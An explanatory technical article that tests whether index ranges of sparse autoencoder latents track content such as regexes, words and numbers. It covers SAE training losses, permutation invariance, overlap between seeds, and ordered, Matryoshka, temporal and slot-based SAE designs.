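# Do Index Ranges of Sparse Autoencoder Features Reflect Content? Testing Claimed Groups of Regex, Word and Number Features

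## Sparse autoencoders, latent indices and labels by range

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into readable parts. Each part has an index, and there are often tens of thousands of them. People sometimes label whole ranges of indices by content, with regular expressions in one range, ordinary words in another, and numbers in a higher one. (A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern for matching strings; `\d{4}` matches any four digits.) Whether such labels can be accurate depends on how the indices are assigned.

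### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation, which later layers compute from. In some parts of the model, each number belongs to a single neuron, so one might hope to interpret the activation one neuron at a time.

This mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular mixture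 of many neurons. This can work because any one piece of text has only a few of the properties.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation x into a longer list z:

z = σ(W_e x + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_e is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from z:

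x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts all of these weights to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the entries of z and multiplies the sum by λ, which drives most of the entries to zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses the same three formulas with slightly different letters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiply each entry of z in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also give the TopK version, which has no penalty and keeps only the K largest entries.

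In a toy example with invented numbers, the activation is x = (3, 2, 4), and the SAE has four units, numbered 0 to 3, with decoder columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The encoder rows are the same four vectors, the encoder offsets are −4, 0, −4 and −0.5, and b_d is zero. Before ReLU the encoder gives −1, 2, 0 and 4.5, so z = (0, 2, 0, 4.5) and only units 1 and 3 are active. The decoder adds 2 × (0, 1, 0) and 4.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to give x̂ = (2.7, 2, 3.6). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.2 × 6.5 = 1.3, and the loss is 1.55. Units 0, 1 and 2 could have rebuilt x exactly, but with a penalty of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the slightly inaccurate reconstruction with two active units has the lower loss.

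Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million units on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 units were active on a token. About 65% of the units in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. A content label on a thousand consecutive indices in that SAE would cover, on average, about 650 units with no observed content.

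### Latent, feature and index

A latent is one unit of an SAE, made up of a row in the encoder matrix and the corresponding column in the decoder matrix. The column is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstructed activation when it fires. A feature is the property of the text that the latent supposedly represents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes a similar one, using "feature" for a concept that the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. Much of the literature is looser. Bricken and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues, and most public tools call the units features. A statement like "These are the regex features" can therefore be mistaken for a plain observation, although it also interprets what the latents represent.

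The gap between a latent and the feature it is named after can be measured. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that fires on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is only 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% at activations above 5. The latent also misses some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", on which a different latent fires. "Arabic script" describes this latent well, but it is a label that someone assigned.

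Even two latents with one name need not be alike in every respect. Suvorikova and colleagues compare latents by decoder direction, by firing pattern and by effect on the model's output, and prove that direction and firing can come apart completely: two latents can share a direction and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion with directions at right angles. Bricken and colleagues found a milder case in practice. Two latents from separately trained models both fired on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE, with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between their effects on the output tokens was negative. (They put this down to noise on tokens that were implausible anyway; both latents raised the one token that mattered, a full stop.)

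A latent's index is its position in the SAE's weight matrices, and it has no meaning outside that SAE. Latent 2357 in the main SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. When they trained another SAE on a second model that differed only in its random seed, the best match for that latent had index 2165. Templeton and colleagues found transit infrastructure at index 3 of their smallest SAE and the Golden Gate Bridge at index 31,164,353 of their largest. The order is also arbitrary within a single standard SAE, because shuffling the latents doesn't change what the SAE computes.

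### What a feature page displays

Most people encounter latents on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent of many published SAEs. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, gives a latent's full identifier as the model, the SAE and the index, in that order, and all three are needed to identify the latent.

Index 20805 is a latent in an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Its page gives two explanations, each written by a different language model: "number ranges in a specific format" and "numerical data and specific values associated with counts or measurements". The page also lists output tokens that the latent makes more likely, including "mph", "kHz" and "MHz", and tokens that it makes less likely, such as "Wilde". These lists fit the measurement explanation better than the one about ranges, since units follow quantities. The latent's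 activation density, the share of tokens it fires on, is 0.090%. The page also shows the latents with the most similar directions and has "Prev" and "Next" buttons that lead to neighbouring indices.

Some latents also have labels that mention regexes. Neuronpedia describes the latent at index 5878 for the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as "references to regular expressions and string validation". Its top output tokens include "regex", "RegExp" and "pattern", and its density is 0.142%. This information leaves it unclear whether the latent fires inside a regex or on prose about regexes, and anyone claiming a group of "regex latents" would need to specify which they meant.

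According to the guide, Neuronpedia gets its explanations by showing a language model a latent's top activations and asking what the latent is about. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that the examples on which a latent fires do not show how reliably it fires on similar text. A latent's page can therefore look convincing even if the latent fails to fire on most of the text it supposedly detects.

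### How a range gets its label

One way to arrive at range labels is to browse a few latents, notice that similar ones have nearby indices, and name the range between them. For example, in the SAE for the earliest layer of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists an explanation about the word "regular" for index 9429, one about regular expressions or special characters for index 11198, and one about the number 26 for index 20617. Someone could conclude from these that words sit below 10,000, regexes between 10,000 and 20,000, and numbers above that. All three latents would fit the labels, but the SAE has more than twenty thousand.

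Apparent patterns in the indices usually disappear when more latents are examined. In the layer-10 SAE, the measurement latent at index 20805 and the latent at index 23779, which one of its explanations ties to numerical patterns with dashes or slashes, might suggest a number range. But index 22706, which lies between them, has explanations about key-value pairs and programming syntax. The other explanation of 23779 is about phrases that start with "by", so it is doubtful that this latent belongs in a number range. The range also would not carry over to other layers, where latents with explanations about numeric ranges are at index 664 (layer 5) and index 1349 (layer 7).

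Latents with similar content sometimes have nearby indices, but this can happen by chance. Bricken and colleagues found three base64 latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents. Two of them, at indices 2357 and 2364, are seven apart; one responds more to letters and the other to digits. The third, at 1544, responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Three indices drawn at random from 4,096 will include a pair that close about once in a hundred draws. Such a pair is probably memorable, but a person who looked into a hundred kinds of text, each with three latents, should expect to find one by chance.

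A table can also make index ranges appear to reflect content, if its author selects latents, sorts them by category and then numbers them in order. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) does this with latents active in decimal comparison, which it labels F00 to F19. A reader who mistakes such labels for latent indices will see a split between index ranges that comes from the author's sorting.

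Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published demonstration that any SAE's latents divide by index into regex, word and number ranges. Such an SAE may still exist, but the split remains a hypothesis that anyone asserting it must support. Researchers do report groups of related latents, but they identify them by means other than index. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a cluster of about a quarter of an SAE's latents that tend to fire on a small number of vocabulary tokens, and identifies it by where the latents lie in activation space.

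### What people do with the label

People usually label latents so that they can choose which ones to use. They can steer the model by raising the chosen latents, monitor text by checking when they fire, or ablate them, which means removing their contribution. Peng and colleagues recall an Anthropic demonstration in which a Golden Gate Bridge direction made a chatbot bring the bridge into every answer. They also review large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods, which suggests there is little room for error even when the latents are chosen carefully. Across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, a classifier that read latents did not beat one that read the model's activations directly, and both prompting and finetuning steered models better than SAEs did.

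A false range label, assigned without care, can mislead both monitoring and ablation. Suppose a hypothetical SAE has 24,576 latents, of which 48 are regex latents spread evenly through the numbering, and somebody has labelled indices 0 to 1,023 as the regex range. That range is one twenty-fourth of the SAE, so it holds about two of the 48. A monitor built on it would flag many other kinds of text and miss most regexes. Ablation could be even more misleading. Removing a thousand assorted latents may well damage the model's handling of regexes along with much else, and an experimenter who measured only the regexes would take the damage as confirmation of the label.

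### Three claims in one label

A statement such as "indices 0 to 1,023 are the regex features" contains three separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

Calling a group of latents "regex features" implies that they fire on regexes and little else. Checking this requires a written definition of a regex and examples of both weak and strong activations, but it doesn't depend on the latents' indices.

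A label for an index range implies that the latents it describes are grouped together in the numbering. Testing this requires labels for latents across the whole SAE, including those outside the proposed range, and a comparison with how closely the same labels would cluster if shuffled. Reading pages only for latents inside the range cannot settle the question, however many pages are read.

The label also implies, at least to anyone who plans to steer or ablate these latents, that the model uses them when it processes regexes. Firing on regexes isn't enough to show this. Bricken and colleagues note that an SAE learns from activations alone and could in principle pick up structure in the training text that plays no part in the model's function. When they trained an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights, it still produced latents for single tokens such as "file" and "nature". Such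 a latent would pass as a word latent if judged by its activation examples. Templeton and colleagues therefore give separate evidence that the concept is present when the latent fires and that intervening on the latent changes the relevant behaviour.

Practical work depends least on the claim about position. If 48 latents respond to regexes and the model uses them, a list of 48 scattered indices will work as well for steering or ablation as a range would. A range is more useful than a list only for predicting what uninspected latents respond to, and for that prediction to hold, there must be some reason for latents with nearby indices to be similar.

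## Why the order of latents is arbitrary in a standard sparse autoencoder

An SAE works equally well with its latents in any order, which takes a few lines of algebra to show. Ordinary training also makes every order equally likely, a stronger claim that depends on how the weights are initialized and how training updates them.

### Reordering an SAE

Let an SAE have m latents, and let P be a permutation matrix, an m × m matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges any list of m numbers. Apply P to the encoder's rows and offsets, and rearrange the decoder's columns to match:

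W_e′ = P W_e,  b_e′ = P b_e,  W_d′ = W_d Pᵀ

Because σ acts on each entry separately, it makes no difference whether the rearranging comes before or after it:

z′ = σ(P W_e x + P b_e) = P σ(W_e x + b_e) = P z

The transpose Pᵀ undoes the rearrangement, so PᵀP cancels out in the decoder:

x̂′ = W_d Pᵀ P z + b_d = W_d z + b_d = x̂

The reconstruction is therefore the same for every activation x. The list z′ holds the same numbers as z in a different order, so the number of active latents and the penalty are also the same. The penalty is unchanged even if it weights each entry by the length of its decoder column, because the entry and its column move together. A TopK SAE keeps the same K values wherever they are in the list.

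Three latents are enough to illustrate this. They start at indices 0, 1 and 2, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder offset | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|---|
| regex | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| word | (0, 1) | −2 | (0, 1) |
| number | (1, 1) | −4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

With x = (3, 2) and b_d = 0, the encoder gives z = (2, 0, 1). The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to get x̂ = (2.6, 0.8). The squared error is 1.6 and the penalty with λ = 0.2 is 0.6, so the loss is 2.2.

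If we move the number latent and its decoder column to the front, the order becomes number, regex, word. The encoder then gives z′ = (1, 2, 0), and the decoder adds the same two vectors as before, so x̂ and the loss don't change. If the decoder columns stayed in their old order, z′ would give (1, 2), a different reconstruction. The other four orders also have a loss of 2.2. All six SAEs compute the same thing, but the regex latent is at index 0 in two of them.

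In general there are m! orders. For the GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 latents, that is a number with about 97,000 digits.

### Why training favours no order

All orders of the latents have the same loss, but training might still favour some of them, for instance by regularly placing latents for common words at low indices. To rule this out, we need a property called exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. For example, the cards in a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, so the fifth card is as likely to be an ace as the first.

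Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, proved that the units in a hidden layer stay exchangeable throughout training if the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution and the update rule doesn't depend on how the units are numbered. The initial weights are exchangeable, meaning that renumbering the units, together with their connections, doesn't change the probability of any set of weights. The gradient for a unit depends on the weights and the data but not on the unit's number, so renumbering before an update has the same result as renumbering afterwards. The weights are therefore still exchangeable after one update, and the same reasoning applies to each later update. Tsuchida and colleagues note that this holds for any batch size and for common optimisers such as SGD, Adam and RMSprop.

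Their theorem is about plain multilayer networks. An SAE is such a network with one hidden layer, plus offsets, a sparsity rule and often extra training steps. The proof carries over if each addition applies the same rule to every latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), for example, training rescales every decoder column to unit length and gives an extra learning signal to latents that have been silent for more than 20 batches. Whether a latent gets that signal depends on its activity, not its index. An encoder row may also start as a copy of its own decoder column, because only the starting weights of different latents need to be independent.

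Before training, every range of a given length therefore has the same expected content. The latents may still influence each other. For instance, once one latent represents base64, another may be less likely to. But this influence doesn't depend on how close their indices are, so latent 501 is no more closely tied to latent 500 than latent 20,000 is.

In the earlier hypothetical SAE, a range of 1,024 indices had about two regex latents on average. A range chosen before training would contain ten or more in only about one training run in 40,000. Searching many ranges after training makes a striking one easier to find, but a permutation test can account for that search. Even so, a clear content range in a standard SAE would be surprising, and would be a reason to check how the SAE's developers initialised, trained and released it.

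### How an order can arise

The assumptions behind exchangeability can fail, for example when the initial weights aren't random. Archetypal SAEs take their starting decoder directions from the cluster centres found by k-means, an algorithm that groups activations into clusters, so latent 12 starts at centre 12. If the centres are ordered by content, perhaps because somebody clustered code before prose, the SAE starts with that order too, and training may preserve it. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trained pairs of archetypal SAEs from the same centres and found that the two decoders stayed nearly identical over 50 million tokens.

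An SAE that starts from another trained SAE inherits the positions of that SAE's latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several trained SAEs and used them to build new SAEs with 16,384 latents, in one version choosing the latents that recurred most often across seeds. Copying these over in order of recurrence would make the new SAE's indices track reproducibility and, to some extent, content. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for latents that almost never recurred, but in only 11.3% for latents that almost always did.

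Sorting latents by firing rate before release could have a similar effect. Latents that almost never recurred fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always recurred, so the rarely firing end of a sorted SAE would probably contain more latents for fragments of words and punctuation. But the content would shift gradually across the index rather than fall into separate blocks for regexes, words and numbers.

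Training can also treat indices differently on purpose, as it does in Matryoshka SAEs and other ordered designs.

### Matching latents across seeds

Since the order is arbitrary, comparing two SAEs index by index is no use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights.

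To compare them, Paulo and Belrose used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average similarity, regardless of index. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B.

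As with the base64 latents mentioned earlier, the partners had unrelated indices. For example, a latent for percent signs after numbers was at 14931 in one SAE and 5456 in the other. Even between an SAE and a randomly shuffled copy of itself, only one latent on average would have the same index, however many latents there were.

However, if two SAEs have the same shape and random seed, latent 500 can start with the same weights in both, and training on similar activations may give it similar content. This wouldn't mean that either SAE orders its latents by content. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that the team had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another group had reported good matches between latents in adjacent layers of these models, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed.

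This matters when confirming a range label by looking at a second SAE. If several number latents have nearby indices in one Gemma Scope SAE, finding the same cluster in the next layer's SAE would be weak confirmation, because both clusters could come from the same random initial weights. A proper replication needs an SAE trained from a different random seed.

Shared starting weights have also misled researchers about consistency. Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs appeared consistent across runs only because the runs began with identical decoders. When they randomised the starting decoders, the distance between two archetypal runs (one minus cosine similarity, averaged over each latent's nearest counterpart) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while the distance between two ordinary TopK runs reached 0.17. The archetypal design therefore made independent runs converge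 toward each other more slowly.

### How much recurs

Researchers disagree about how poor the overlap is. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a universal list of the model's features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, think this is too pessimistic. They treat two decoders as equivalent if reordering and rescaling the columns of one gives the other, and measure consistency by the average cosine similarity of the columns under the best one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80.

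The results disagree partly because they use different measures. An average partly counts imperfect matches, whereas the 42% includes only latents that pass a threshold in both the encoder and the decoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, the share above 0.7 and the stricter count.

But the SAEs probably differed too. In an earlier post on SAEs of the same size and on the same layer, Paulo and Belrose's group, EleutherAI, reported an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. The overall average was therefore below 0.72, compared with 0.80 for Song and colleagues, although the post averages encoder and decoder similarities and the later work uses only the decoder. (The post also reported a shared fraction of 53%, so the 42% is not very firm.) Song and colleagues chose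 the training settings that gave the highest consistency. They also used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more.

Training length doesn't explain this gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and got the lower overlap, while Song and colleagues used 500 million. Training length does matter in general. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that SAEs on a small arithmetic model stopped improving at reconstruction by epoch 20, while their similarity across seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

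Studies also disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 SAEs more consistent, with 76% to 81% of their latents recurring in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 50% to 62% for TopK, but the L1 SAEs generally reconstructed activations less accurately. Brzozowski and Chung mention different numbers of dead latents as a possible reason for the disagreement. This seems plausible, since a latent that never fires is unlikely to resemble any latent in another SAE.

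For a claimed regex group, firing rate may matter more than any of these averages. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents in their TopK SAEs and 0.96 for the most frequent. Regexes are rare in ordinary text, so a latent for a particular kind of regex may well be missing if the SAE is trained again.

### Whether unmatched latents mean anything

Latents can still be meaningful even though their order is arbitrary. Reordering them changes their indices but not what they fire on. Low overlap between seeds is a more serious worry, but many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose describe one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for distinguishing text on which the latent fires from other text, even though the latent's similarity to its partner in the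 other SAE was only 0.10.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretable latents can also come from a model with shuffled weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations of the latents could again score highly, but few latents recurred across seeds. In the SAEs for the trained model, the average latent recurred in about 75% of other runs. Removing latents that almost always recurred damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many that almost never did.

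Gerasimov and colleagues found that those unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided the region differently. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a shared plane, SAEs found the plane, but individual latents within it recurred only about a quarter of the time. The team doesn't claim this explains every unstable latent in a real model. If it applies to regexes, two SAEs could both represent them well using latents that don't match one to one and have unrelated indices.

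## Sparse autoencoders trained to give index ranges a role

The order of latents in a standard SAE is arbitrary because the loss does not depend on it. Some researchers have trained SAEs with losses that do depend on the index, so that a latent's position usually gives some information about how much it contributes to reconstruction or how long it stays active. Only supervised designs tie an index to a named kind of content.

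### Matryoshka SAEs

Large SAEs tend to lose their general latents. Sparsity favours one active latent over two, so a single latent for commas can replace a pair for "punctuation mark" and "comma", until no latent represents punctuation in general. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent this by making the first latents work without the rest. They choose prefix sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the size of the whole SAE, and add up the reconstruction errors of all the prefixes:

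L = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from only latents 0 to mᵢ − 1, and L_aux is an extra term that helps revive silent latents. Latents in the first group contribute to every reconstruction in the sum, but those in the last group contribute only to the full one. The loss is therefore lower when the first group holds latents useful on a wide range of text.

The three-latent example from the previous section, whose numbers are invented, shows which swaps matter. On x = (3, 2), the regex, word and number latents have activations 2, 0 and 1. With prefix sizes of 2 and 3, the first group has two latents and the second has one.

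| First group | Second group | Error, first group only | Error, all three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regex, word | number | 5 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| word, regex | number | 5 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| regex, number | word | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| word, number | regex | 7.2 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Swapping the regex and word latents inside the first group changes nothing. Swapping the word and number latents across the group boundary lowers the sum from 6.6 to 3.2, because the word latent is inactive on this activation. A different arrangement might give a lower sum on another activation, and training averages over all activations. Latents can therefore be reordered freely within a group, as in a standard SAE, but not across groups.

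The order of latents within each group is still arbitrary. One public set of Matryoshka SAEs for three Gemma models, which Neuronpedia lists as "res-matryoshka-dc", has 32,768 latents per SAE and prefix sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The groups reduce the number of equivalent orders from a number with about 134,000 digits to one with about 123,000. Three quarters of the latents are in the last group.

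This set's developers expect the most frequent concepts at indices 0 to 127 and the next most frequent at 128 to 511. One of their example latents from the first group, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fires (very noisily) on prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Prepositions would be in that group because they are common, and latents for rarer words could be anywhere in the later groups, so finding several similar latents among the first 128 would not show that the range is reserved for words.

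Bussmann and colleagues also tried random prefixes, with new sizes drawn for each batch. A boundary can then fall between almost any two latents, so swapping almost any pair changes the average loss at least slightly. But a boundary rarely falls between two latents with nearby indices, so training puts little pressure on their order.

### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, Google's release for the Gemma 3 models, is the largest collection of SAEs discussed here with this kind of training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Gemma Scope 2* that they used Matryoshka training but don't give the prefix sizes. The Matryoshka training is easy to miss because their main loss formulas contain only a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. The nested loss comes up in a passage on initialising other models and in an appendix.

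The appendix compares firing rates with indices for SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Early latents fire much more often than late ones, but the indices don't strictly follow firing rate. This is expected because, as McDougall and colleagues point out, a latent's contribution to the loss is its firing rate multiplied by its average contribution when it fires. A rare latent with a large effect can therefore have an early index.

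Without the prefix sizes, one can't tell whether latents 100 and 900, for example, were interchangeable during training. Anyone making a claim about a particular range in Gemma Scope 2 would have to find the sizes in the released files or code, or ask the developers. Abrupt drops in a plot of firing rate against index might give an estimate of the boundaries.

### Ordered SAEs

If every prefix counts, every position is its own group. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train ordered SAEs with the loss

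L = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂_ℓ‖²

where x̂_ℓ uses only the first ℓ latents and p(ℓ) is the weight on that prefix. Swapping any two latents now generally changes the loss.

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that the SAE with the lowest loss recovers the true directions in the data from most to least frequent. The theorem assumes that each data point is an exact, non-negative combination of a few of these directions, and that the directions are different enough for that combination to be unique. The ordering seems to hold, even approximately, only if the directions also have similar strengths. For example, suppose two directions are at right angles, and the first is present in 10% of the data with strength 1 and the second in 5% with strength 2. Omitting the first adds 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 to the average error, and omitting the second adds 0.05 × 2² = 0.2, so the loss is lower when the rarer direction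 comes first.

To test the order in practice, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds, paired their latents by decoder direction, and computed the rank correlation between the partners' indices:

orderedness = 1 − 6 Σⱼ (j − μ(j))² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of latents and μ(j) is the index of latent j's partner. An orderedness of 1 means that every latent has the same index as its partner, and unrelated orders give about 0. If the first two latents in a three-latent SAE swap indices and the third keeps its own, the sum is 2 and the orderedness is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

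On artificial data with 100 true directions of decreasing frequency, ordered SAEs matched the true order with a score of 0.73, compared with 0.02 for standard SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, the score between ordered SAEs reached almost 0.8. Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes scored close to 0 over their first 128 latents, which formed a single group, and around 0.5 when later groups were included. A latent's group is therefore consistent across seeds to some extent, but its place within the group is not, which fits the swapping argument.

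A reproducible order doesn't guarantee reproducible latents. Wang and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. Over all 4,096 latents, the ordered SAEs were less stable than the Matryoshka SAEs. The ordered SAEs were more stable at the start of the numbering, but random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs overtook them somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Regex latents are likely to be rare, so they would probably be in the less stable part of the numbering.

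Ordered SAEs on the smaller Pythia-70M can look more consistent than they are. When Wang and colleagues trained pairs on two different text collections but with the same seed, orderedness over the full SAE was nearly 1.0 and stability was 0.8. They suspect that the later latents hadn't moved far from their shared starting weights, and a comparison with those weights supports this. The shared seed in the first Gemma Scope collection can mislead in the same way.

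### Temporal SAEs

Ordering latents by persistence requires comparing neighbouring tokens. In a passage about photosynthesis, the topic stays the same from one token to the next, while the part of speech changes. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve the first h latents for slowly changing content, which they call high-level. In their main experiments, these are the first 20% of about 16,000 latents.

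The loss is a Matryoshka loss with two prefixes, the first h latents and the whole SAE, plus a contrastive term. Let z_t be the activations of the first h latents on token t. For each pair of adjacent tokens in a batch, the contrastive term includes

−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σⱼ exp s(z_t, z⁽ʲ⁾_{t−1}) ]

where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over the preceding tokens of all pairs in the batch, including this one. The term is small if the high-level activations resemble those on the previous token more than those on tokens from elsewhere. With two pairs and invented similarities of 0.9 within the passage and 0.1 across passages, it is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.5, it is 0.69. (Bhalla and colleagues add the same term with the two tokens' roles reversed.) Reordering the first h latents changes none of these similarities, so position within the high-level part is still arbitrary.

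In one of several checks on the separation, Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly each active latent changes between tokens, relative to the change in the model's own activation. On Gemma-2-2B the score was 0.10 for the high-level part and 0.15 for the rest, where lower means smoother. A Matryoshka SAE with the same 20:80 split scored 0.15 and 0.12, so nesting alone doesn't put persistent latents first. These results confirm that the contrastive term has its intended effect, but they can't show that the persistent latents represent meaning, because training optimised something close to smoothness.

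The better evidence comes from labels that were not used in training. Bhalla and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and plotted the SAE activations in two dimensions. High-level activations clustered by subject and question, and the others more by part of speech. Probes trained separately on the two parts showed the same specialisation. In the Matryoshka SAE, however, the first part accounted for almost all of the probes' accuracy on every task, including part of speech.

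Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that a preset partition builds the experimenter's assumptions into the result. Their alternative gives each latent a learned persistence λⱼ between 0 and 1. The latent keeps a running state,

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

where aⱼ(t) is its activation on the current token, and the decoder reads this state. A λⱼ near 0 gives a latent that follows the current token, and a λⱼ near 1 gives one that averages over many. Luo and colleagues found a continuous spread, with many fast latents and a small tail of slow ones. They call the top 1% slow, and a probe on the slowest latents predicted the subject of a text almost as well as one on latents selected using subject labels. The loss doesn't refer to the index, so there is no reason for the slow latents to be next to each other.

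The objection is right that a temporal SAE is poor evidence that the model itself has two kinds of feature, let alone in a ratio of 20 to 80. The results depend on where the boundary is set. When Bhalla and colleagues used a 50:50 split on Pythia-160M, probe accuracy rose by 0.09 for identifying the question and fell by 0.08 for part of speech. The range label is still true of the SAE with the 20:80 split, whose first fifth holds slower latents because the researchers trained it that way.

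### Slots for supplied concepts

An SAE can be trained to have an index that stands for a chosen concept by supplying the concept during training. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this for facts about people. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about invented biographies, froze it, and trained an SAE with 10,000 ordinary latents followed by six slots, one for each relation (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city). The slots are at indices 10,000 to 10,005, counting from 0.

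Training starts with the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. A second phase adds three terms:

L = L_SAE + λ_align L_align + λ_⊥ L_⊥ + λ_val L_val

L_align is a classification loss that is low when the slot for the question's relation is the most active of the six. L_⊥ penalises correlation between the slots and the ordinary latents, to keep information about a relation in its slot. L_val trains a small extra network to predict the answer from the slots alone. Swapping two slots without also swapping their labels would raise L_align, but the ordinary latents are still interchangeable.

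At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active one on all test questions with familiar wording and on 91% of questions with new wording, where chance is 17%. Yang and colleagues then tried to change the model's answer by adding another slot's decoder direction to the activation. For example, a question about a birth date should get the person's university as its answer if they add the university direction. This worked in 85% of cases at strength 2 but only 23% at strength 10. (Their abstract gives 94.8%, which doesn't match the tables.)

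Their loss ablations are especially relevant to range labels because they show that a slot can fire on the right questions without controlling the output, and vice versa. Without L_⊥, the correct slot was still the most active on 69% of newly worded questions, but swaps succeeded less than 5% of the time. Such a slot would look reasonably well labelled from its activation examples but would be nearly useless for steering. Without L_val, the correct slot was the most active only about as often as chance, yet swaps succeeded 72% of the time, although at the very high strength of 100.

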